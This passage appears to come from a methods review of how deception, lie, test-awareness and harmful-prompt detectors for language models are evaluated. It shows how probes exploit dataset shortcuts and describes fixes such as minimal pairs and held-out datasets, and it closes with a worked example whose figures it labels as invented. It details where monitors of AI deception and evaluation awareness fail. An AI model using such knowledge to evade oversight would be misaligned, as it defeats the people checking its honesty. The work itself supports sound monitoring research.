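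Noël does not claim that the published scores are meaningless. Three of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above the scrambled directions with one prompt format, but none did so with both. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported across 15 models also held after the only correction Noël could apply to it, which accounted for the choice of the best layer and lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not run the scrambled-direction check on those models.

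### Stress tests of lie detectors

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of lie detection so far in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They rebuilt eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and tried them on falsehoods that language models produce in role-play. They told three models to adopt 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal party member from Orwell's *1984*, and asked questions on which the persona's beliefs contradict the facts. The same models also answered as ordinary assistants. The dataset has 8,916 answers.

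In the plain version of this dataset, every false answer follows a persona instruction and every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe that only detected the instruction would get an AUROC of 1. The team therefore built a second version in which both the true and the false answers follow the persona instruction.

They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is more probable. In another, the persona privately holds a false belief. In the third, the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The probe then has to rank a correct 13 in round brackets above an incorrect 11 in square brackets.

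These AUROCs are for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every false answer as more truthful than the true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the persona instruction | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
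| Facts after an honest or untruthful instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction, token by token | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or to be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
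| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, but two of them drop below chance once the instruction no longer reveals the answer. In the last column, eight of the nine earlier versions score below chance. Models learn in training both to follow instructions and to be honest, so in most training data for probes an honest answer is also an obedient one. The probes therefore probably learned to detect obedience along with honesty, or instead of it.

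A larger training set did not help. The probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt had by far the largest training set of the eight, at 129,776 replies, and it has the lowest score in the last column. Pairing the replies removed the instruction as a cue, which probably explains why the probe's score held steady between the first two columns, but it left the link between honesty and obedience in place.

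The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" is the exception on obedience, but it is no better overall. It scored 0.000 on the test with private false beliefs, meaning it got every comparison backwards.

In June 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested deception probes on honest texts that look deceptive. They used two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-played characters. In the test texts, the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", rehearsed an actor's line, or translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie. None of these texts is meant to fool the user, so every flag counts as a false positive.

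Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of the sarcastic remarks, the game answers and the rehearsed lines. They flagged fewer than 36 percent of the translations and paraphrases, and of a visiting alien's statements. The alien may be an easy case, since in the example Gupta and colleagues print, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. The role-play probe flagged 96 percent of a medieval peasant's sincere mistakes, while the instruction probe flagged 4 percent.

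A false positive rate also depends on the threshold. If sarcasm raises every score a little, honest remarks can cross the threshold even though a real lie in the same style would score higher. Gupta and colleagues had only honest texts, so they could not check for this. They say their results may not hold for other probes, training sets or models.

The two studies define lying differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so their role-played medieval physician is lying. Gupta and colleagues count their medieval peasant as honest because the peasant doesn't intend to deceive. Both studies tested versions of the same two probes, but flagging a role-played falsehood counts as a correct detection in the first study and a false positive in the second. Anyone who reports a lie detector's score therefore needs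 to say whether it is meant to flag all falsehoods or only those intended to deceive. A probe that flags all falsehoods could be useful against misinformation, but it would be a poor detector of scheming because it would also flag jokes.

### Truthful answers that begin with "No"

Even a dataset of plain questions and answers can reveal which answers are true. TruthfulQA is a popular benchmark about common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, hid the questions and gave a logistic regression six facts about the wording of each answer:

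- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the vocabulary is

Both answers to each question went in the same fold. The classifier labelled 68.9 percent of the 1,580 answers correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and its AUROC was 0.715. Most of its advantage over guessing came from two negation features, without which the AUROC fell to 0.592.

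Negation and truth are linked here because of the choice of questions. When a question asks whether a popular myth is right, "No" is usually the correct reply, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. A truth probe trained on these answers could learn that denials are true, and then fail on a text that denies a real fact. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem, in which earlier truth probes misclassified the negated versions of their own training statements.

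The same six features do even better on some benchmarks of hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. On HaluEval QA, they give an AUROC of 0.973. The invented answers there average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a detector could just flag long answers. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has 14,900 test items, of which 10,000 are copied from HaluEval QA, and the six features score 0.971 on that part. A team that trained a detector on HaluEval QA and confirmed it on HaluBench would be relying on the same length difference both times.

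Not every high score achieved without the question is due to surface features. Namjoo and colleagues mention a language model that learned to pick the right TruthfulQA answer from the two options alone and succeeded 83 percent of the time, but it may have relied on factual knowledge. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its lower score is stronger evidence of surface cues.

### Harmful requests and their vocabulary

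People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful, so harm detectors may have better labels than lie detectors, but the words alone are enough to predict many of those labels. In October 2026, Wu and Wei examined 26 public safety datasets on topics such as toxic comments, jailbreaks (prompts that push a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They trained a classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and kept related items, such as those from the same conversation or template, in the same fold. Only 14 of the datasets had enough separate groups to give a reliable score, and the classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

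Wu and Wei also trained a probe that reads every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. With just 32 labelled examples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on 7 of the 14 datasets. This could equally mean that the model has a clear internal notion of harm or that the datasets are easy.

Their conclusion that words alone separate the labels in every dataset is too strong for the lowest scores, since a classifier scoring 0.70 ranks three pairs in ten incorrectly. With all the available labels, the probe scored at least 0.898 on every dataset, so the activations evidently provided information beyond word counts on the dataset where word counts did worst.

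Noël found the same weakness in a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study why models refuse requests. Word counts had an AUROC of 0.993 there as well, and length alone had 0.799.

Vocabulary can be legitimate evidence of harm. A request for counterfeit banknotes is likely to contain words that a request for a cake recipe does not, and a filter for everyday traffic can reasonably use them. But an attacker can avoid these words or write the request in code, and a novelist or a nurse may use them innocently. A high score on these datasets is little evidence that a filter handles either case correctly. Wu and Wei therefore built new datasets from minimal pairs, in which the harmful and harmless versions share most of their words.

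### What activations add to the words

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes treating a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority rule and a classifier that sees only the text. By that standard, some probes add little. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A word classifier on the models' replies had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.97, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher.

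Other probes do much better than classifiers that rely on surface cues. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reach an AUROC of 0.904 on toxicity but only 0.83 on sentiment, where a probe reaches 0.97. Word counts can't handle a phrase like "not bad". *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes can tell which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text classifiers.

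The best evidence of this sort about deception comes from *The Point of No Return* (2026), which tries to predict where in its written reasoning a model commits to deceiving. Word-based classifiers stayed near chance while activations carried a useful signal, so word counts can't explain that signal.

Outscoring a word-count classifier is only weak evidence that a probe detects more than surface cues, because a language model's activations also record word order, layout and punctuation, which the probe could use. The comparison is most informative when the probe does no better than the classifier, because vocabulary alone is then enough to explain the probe's score.

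### Whether the model has the concept

A model may represent a concept even if a probe for it relies on a surface cue. The probe may use the cue because it shifts the activations more than the concept does.

The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues is the clearest demonstration. Its training examples include questions that the model is told to answer wrongly, so the true answer is sometimes disobedient and improbable. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression and uses activations from the same model as the other probes. On answers that follow a persona instruction, it scored 0.976, while the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 0.328. The activations already contained the information about truth, and better training data made it usable.

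The new probe's perfect score when the true answer breaks an instruction is less impressive, since the team designed the training data to break the link between truth and following instructions. The persona results are stronger evidence, because the training data contained no personas and the probe still scored at least 0.900 on the persona tests in all three models. But removing known cues may leave others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special datasets, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona instruction. Some other, unidentified cue must have caused that low score.

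There is also positive evidence for test awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on just 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. A probe trained this way has little chance to learn exam layout. In six models from four families, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from the prompts of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of four models during generation made them talk more about being in a test, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

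That experiment changes the model's behaviour, which word counts cannot do. The 0.7 is still doubtful because it is the best result from many layers, and because the chats and benchmark prompts still differ in source and style. The training prompts also mention an evaluator explicitly, so the direction might represent evaluators as a topic, which would also make the model talk about them. On individual prompts, the probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

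A probe and its model may also use different information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down the activations of Gemma 2 9B into separate features, then ranked them by how much a truth probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's own answer of "true" or "false". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The probe's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the model's mistakes, and a probe that works well does not show that the model acts on the same information.

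Devbunova studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues tested two probes on one model, so their percentages should not be applied to other models. Their qualitative results are more likely to carry over, because other teams found similar failures in other models. In Noël's experiment, the wording of the prompts mattered more than the choice of model in all three model families, but the size of the effect differed a lot between families. Von Klinski and colleagues saw the same failures in the two Gemma models as in Llama, often more severely. None of their models had more than 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may represent truth and testing more clearly.

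The findings about datasets don't have this limitation, because the six-feature classifier and the word counts don't use a language model's activations. The same shortcuts in TruthfulQA and the 14 safety datasets will be available to a probe on any model, however capable.

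## Test designs that remove the shortcut

A surface-only baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but the shortcut stays in the data and can raise every later score. To measure how well a detector works without the shortcut, a team has to change the data or repeat the procedure on a different model. The simplest changes address one known cue, while stronger ones also address cues that nobody has thought of.

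### Matching the classes on a known cue

If deceptive transcripts tend to be longer than honest ones, a team can pair each deceptive transcript with an honest one of about the same length and discard any left unpaired. Length then hardly predicts the label, but the classes can still differ in other ways.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, did this for detectors of AI-written text. They used two collections of answers to questions, half written by people and half by a language model (ChatGPT in HC3 and Mistral-7B in ELI5). Language models tend to write longer answers, so the team matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20 percent. This kept 46,210 of 46,726 texts in HC3 and 28,578 of 30,000 in ELI5.

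These are the AUROCs of three of their detectors after matching:

| Detector | HC3 only | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | ELI5 only | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 text statistics | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| Gradient boosting, over 60 text statistics | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 0.9998 | 0.966 |

The random forest uses only statistics such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. It still separates the classes almost perfectly within each collection, so removing the length difference left plenty of other cues. Much of what it learned from one collection did not carry over to the other.

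Some of those cues may be real habits of one language model that another doesn't share. About 69 percent of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as the ELI5 ones, so the biggest difference between the collections is probably which model wrote the machine answers. Other cues may be accidental, such as answers that break off mid-sentence, which would be easy to spot and may have happened to Mistral's longest answers because it could write at most 150 tokens for each. All the results use matched texts, so they don't show how much the matching lowered the scores.

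A 20 percent tolerance also allows a small difference in length, for instance if the machine answer is usually longer in each pair. It is worth rerunning a length-only rule after matching to check that its AUROC is close to 0.5. This check can still miss a difference confined to a few outliers, like the odd characters that Das and colleagues found in some captions.

On a skewed dataset, the size of the rare class limits the number of pairs. One-to-one matching also raises that class's prevalence to one half, so accuracy, F1 and MCC are no longer comparable with their values before matching. Both matching and crossing a cue with the label, as Devbunova did with exam format, require someone to identify the cue first.

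### Leaving out a whole dataset

A leave-one-dataset-out test can catch cues that nobody has named, provided they differ between datasets:

1. Collect several datasets that are labelled for the same property.
2. Set one aside and train on all the others, choosing the layer, threshold and other settings without looking at it.
3. Score the classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

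In ordinary cross-validation, each dataset contributes items to both the training and test folds, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can often guess the label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes for classifiers of malicious prompts. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17 to leave out in turn, and trained logistic regression probes on the activations of four language models:

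| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The official test sets for six of the datasets did not reveal the problem. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on them because they come from the same sources as the training data.

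Ordinary cross-validation is so easy on this benchmark because most of its datasets contain only one class. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Ranking prompts only by the share of their source dataset that is malicious would give an AUROC of about 0.97, calculated from the published proportions. A probe can easily pick up the source dataset from the activations. A classifier that Fomin trained to name it was right 96.6 percent of the time on activations broken down into separate features, and 89.1 percent of the time on raw activations.

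Average scores hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe got 96.7 percent of the prompts right on one left-out dataset and 42.8 percent on another, HarmBench, where every prompt is malicious. The results also depend on the model. On the InjecAgent dataset, the Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of the malicious prompts, and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts

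Leaving a dataset out of training removes its quirks, but it can also remove a kind of item that no other dataset contains. The classifier is then tested on a new task, so its score can fall even if it had not relied on a shortcut.

Two of Fomin's datasets illustrate the difference. The probe's accuracy on the Enron collection of ordinary e-mails was 99.2 percent on held-out items but 82.6 percent when the whole collection was left out of training. The other datasets built from e-mails are almost entirely malicious, so the probe may have learned a shortcut, treating the e-mail format as a sign of malice. Accuracy on Mosscap also fell, from 99.5 to 79.4 percent, but Mosscap is the only dataset in its attack category, so without it the probe had no examples of that category to learn from.

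Fomin also left out whole categories at a time. Accuracy on the two datasets of direct requests for harmful content was 71.1 percent when only one was left out of training and 44.6 percent when both were, so much of the probe's accuracy on each came from training on the other. In two other categories, leaving out the related datasets as well lowered accuracy by a point or less. Training on one dataset in these categories apparently did little to improve accuracy on the others, even though they share a category name.

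The same problem is likely with deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote training prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. A probe trained only on bluffs could miss a forgery even if it didn't rely on any shortcut.

Part of the gap may also come from how Fomin calculated the AUROC. It can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all the left-out datasets. The pooled figure compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. If one classifier's scores all run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC drops even if each ranks prompts well. Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between left-out datasets, which suggests that this happened. Such differences in scores are a weakness in a detector that needs a fixed threshold, but they aren't evidence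 of a shortcut.

Seven standard fixes failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the classifier so that its internal representation does not reveal the source dataset. Their effects on average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, so a developer can't delete the first kind without affecting the second.

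In a further analysis, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only about 0.001, apparently because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment firmly supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary cross-validation greatly overstates how well these probes do on a new collection.

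### What leaving out a dataset costs

For a logistic regression, training one classifier per dataset takes minutes each time. The bigger cost is in the number of independent tests.

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a study of recognising drones by their radio signals, explains that how far an estimate can be off depends on the number of separate recordings, not the number of segments cut from them. Here each dataset corresponds to a recording. Fomin's 95 percent interval for the Llama probe's pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, assumes that all 105,034 prompts are independent. If each of the 17 datasets counts as one observation, the interval for the probe's average accuracy of 80.6 percent is roughly 72 to 89 percent.

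The test also misses any cue that the datasets share. If every team in a field generates its deceptive transcripts with the same kind of instruction, a detector of that instruction will pass each time. Duplicate prompts can also leak between the training and test data. About 10.5 percent of Fomin's prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact duplicate in another dataset. Fomin writes that leaving out a dataset eliminates this leakage, but the copies in the other datasets stay in the training data.

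Differences in class proportions also complicate the comparison. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) uses the same design for facial movement detectors and warns that prevalence differs between its five datasets. One movement has a prevalence of 0.648 in one dataset and 0.011 in another, so a detector that flagged every example would get an F1 of 0.79 on the first and 0.02 on the second.

### Minimal pairs

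A minimal pair is two items with opposite labels and the same text, except for the part that decides the label. This holds nearly everything fixed, including cues that nobody has noticed. A classifier that reads only the shared text must give both items the same score. Across a set of such pairs, the positives and negatives therefore have the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

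Wu and Wei built six datasets this way after finding that word counts could predict the labels in public ones. For their dataset on truth, they took facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, and put them into fixed sentences, with one template for each of 37 relations such as birthplace or political party. To make the false version, they replaced the answer with one that is true of somebody else. One pair reads:

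- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army." (true)
- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps." (false)

Since the Marine Corps is the right answer for other people, a classifier can't succeed just by learning that certain answers are false. Wu and Wei also put each relation entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning the typical answers to one kind of question.

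The other datasets follow the same principle. For sycophancy, a user makes a true or false claim, and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. For policy violations, the same content appears with a rule it breaks and with one it doesn't. For general harm, an AI model rewrote harmful requests and gave each a harmless counterpart. Two more datasets place these paired requests inside identical surrounding text.

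Pairs made the task much harder for the probes. Thirty-two labels had often been enough for a high AUROC on the public datasets, but on the truth pairs they left probes close to chance. With a million labels, AUROC rose from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.944 on the largest (72 billion).

Wu and Wei fitted a formula to these results. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels,

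floor = 0.15 × N^−0.22

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 200 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.45, or an AUROC of 0.55. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, and a simpler probe that reads one token needs fewer labels. Still, a team that gets an AUROC of 0.99 on a public dataset with 200 labels has reason to suspect that its task was much easier than the one the formula was fitted to.

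The errors also depend on which facts the model has learned. A small model may never have learned which branch Bruce Darnell served in, and then its activations can't show whether the sentence is true. Some of the improvement with size probably comes from larger models having learned more facts.

Even in these pairs, spelling revealed the answer for two relations in the test set. A classifier that read one sentence at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on subclasses. For example, one true sentence gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi, and the paired false sentence gives it as Angelo. Wu and Wei had removed facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, but that filter doesn't catch two spellings of the same name. They left both relations in the test set, so the probes could have used the cue too.

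Writing pairs by hand or with a language model introduces other cues. In the general harm dataset, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful version than only in the harmless one, and 14,815 more had "own" only in the harmless version than only in the harmful one. Wu and Wei kept a running count of such words as the pairs were written and later edited many of the pairs, which cut the imbalances to 7,377 for "never" and 5,988 for "own", out of about 523,000 pairs. The pairs are also less minimal than their name suggests, with a median of seven changed words. Another model flagged the labels of 5.26 percent of the pairs as questionable, and the team kept those pairs.

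A test made of pairs shows whether a detector responds to the feature that decides the label, but only for the contrasts its writers thought to include. It doesn't estimate performance in everyday use, where positives don't make up half the items and most negatives look nothing like a positive. A few dozen pairs are far too few to train on but enough for a useful test, so even a team with little data can benefit.

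### Running the procedure on a model that can't hold the signal

Some claims are about the model rather than the text, such as that it has kept traces of its training data or that its activations reveal an intention to deceive. A team can test such a claim by repeating the whole procedure on a model that can't contain the signal, because any score that remains must come from the data.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues used this control in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of whether a given table had been in the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. They fed each table to the model in many altered forms, recorded the model's responses, and trained a classifier to distinguish training tables from other tables by those responses. Then they did the same with TabPFN-2.5, a model trained only on freshly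 generated artificial tables. It had not been trained on any of the tested tables, so differences in its responses could come only from differences between the tables themselves.

The table gives the AUROCs for two kinds of classifier:

| Audited model | Logistic regression, audited model | Logistic regression, blind model | Gradient boosting, audited model | Gradient boosting, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
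| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.972 | 0.714 | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| TabDPT | 0.675 | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.662 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.510 | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.503 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.482 | 0.528 |

The blind model's 0.70 on the first set of tables shows that the tables differ in ways unrelated to training. SAP-RPT-1-OSS scores far higher, which is good evidence that it retains traces of its training tables. TabDPT's AUROC of 0.675 is not evidence of a leak by itself, because the blind model gets 0.686 on the same tables. TabDPT scores 0.060 higher than the blind model with gradient boosting and 0.084 higher with a third classifier. Wahdany and colleagues conclude that TabDPT leaks, but the evidence is weak because it depends so much on the choice of classifier.

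The control is more reliable the more closely the blind model resembles the audited one. TabPFN-2.5 has a different design and was trained on artificial tables, while SAP-RPT-1-OSS and TabDPT were trained on real ones. TabPFN-2.5 may therefore respond less to differences between real tables, which would make the leak look larger than it is. A copy of the audited model trained without the tables in question would be a better control, but it requires a full training run.

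For probes, an alternative that needs little compute is to compare the network with an untrained copy that has random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this with a network that designs molecules. A probe predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the untrained one. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but the probe's score was not evidence of that. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for readable features, with scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained ones. Similar inputs remain similar after passing through random weights, so an untrained network can score well above 0.5, and a trained network's score should be compared with the untrained network's score.

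A deception probe can easily beat an untrained network, because any trained model represents the meaning of a text better than random weights do. A stricter control is a second trained model of similar ability that reads the same transcripts but didn't write them. It has access to whatever the text reveals but not to the first model's intentions.

### The checks applied to the 200 transcripts

The invented detector caught 16 of 20 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged 18 of 180 honest ones. It beat the trivial baselines on balanced accuracy, and a permutation test ruled out luck. The team can therefore say the detector's flags are associated with the labels in this collection. The results below are also invented.

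Suppose a rule based only on length flags long transcripts as deceptive, catching 14 of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagging 27 honest ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.775, compared with the detector's 0.85. The detector catches two more deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags nine fewer honest ones, so the team can't yet claim that the detector has learned much besides length. If the rule had scored about 0.5, the team could have ruled out length as the explanation, but not other cues.

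**Matching on length.** Suppose 15 of the deceptive transcripts have an honest partner of similar length, and the other five are longer than any honest transcript. Among the matched pairs, the detector flags 12 of the 15 deceptive transcripts and 5 of the 15 honest ones. Its informedness drops from 0.70 to 0.47, so length probably accounted for part of the original score. Flagging 17 of these 30 transcripts at random would catch 12 or more deceptive ones only about 1 percent of the time. The team can now say that the detector uses something other than length, but they don't know what it is.

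**Leaving out a source.** Suppose the transcripts come from four sources, each with 5 deceptive and 45 honest ones. If all the deceptive transcripts came from one source, leaving it out would leave none to train on. The team retrains the detector four times, leaving out a different source each time, and it catches 5, 4, 4 and 0 of the deceptive transcripts in the source left out, with few false alarms. The first three results support using it on similar new sources. Catching none in the fourth is a serious warning, although it is compatible with a long-run sensitivity of up to 0.43.

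The team should then read the fourth source. If its transcripts involve concealment and the others involve false statements, the detector may have failed because its training data had no examples of concealment. Adding such examples from a fifth source to the training data would test this. If the detector still caught nothing in the fourth source, a shortcut in the first three sources would be the more likely explanation.

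**Minimal pairs.** The team writes 20 new pairs in which an assistant reads a log and reports whether a backup worked. Within a pair, the report is the same and only the log differs, so the report is true in one case and false in the other. The assistant reports success in half of the pairs and failure in the other half, so the word "failed" in the log doesn't give the label away. Suppose the detector scores the false report higher in 17 of the 20 pairs. Guessing would do that well about 0.1 percent of the time.

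This would justify saying that the detector responds to whether a report matches the log, but not that it recognises deception, because a model can also misreport a log by mistake. The team also wrote these reports itself, so they reflect no intention of the model's that a probe could detect.

**A blind model.** Suppose the detector is a probe, and the team wants to claim that it detects the intentions of the model that wrote the transcripts. To test this, the team needs new pairs of replies that the model worded itself, one honest and one deceptive, to the same request. The team also trains the same kind of probe on a second model that only reads the transcripts. If the original probe picks the deceptive reply in 17 of 20 pairs and the second probe picks it in 16, the text alone can explain the result. The detector may still be useful for flagging transcripts, but the claim about intentions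 has no support.

If the second probe classifies only 11 pairs correctly, the first model's activations may contain something a reader can't get from the text. With only 20 pairs, though, the evidence is weak, and the p-value for the difference could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, depending on how much the two probes' errors overlap. The first model may also just be better at representing text. The team would need more pairs and several reading models to claim it had found an intention.
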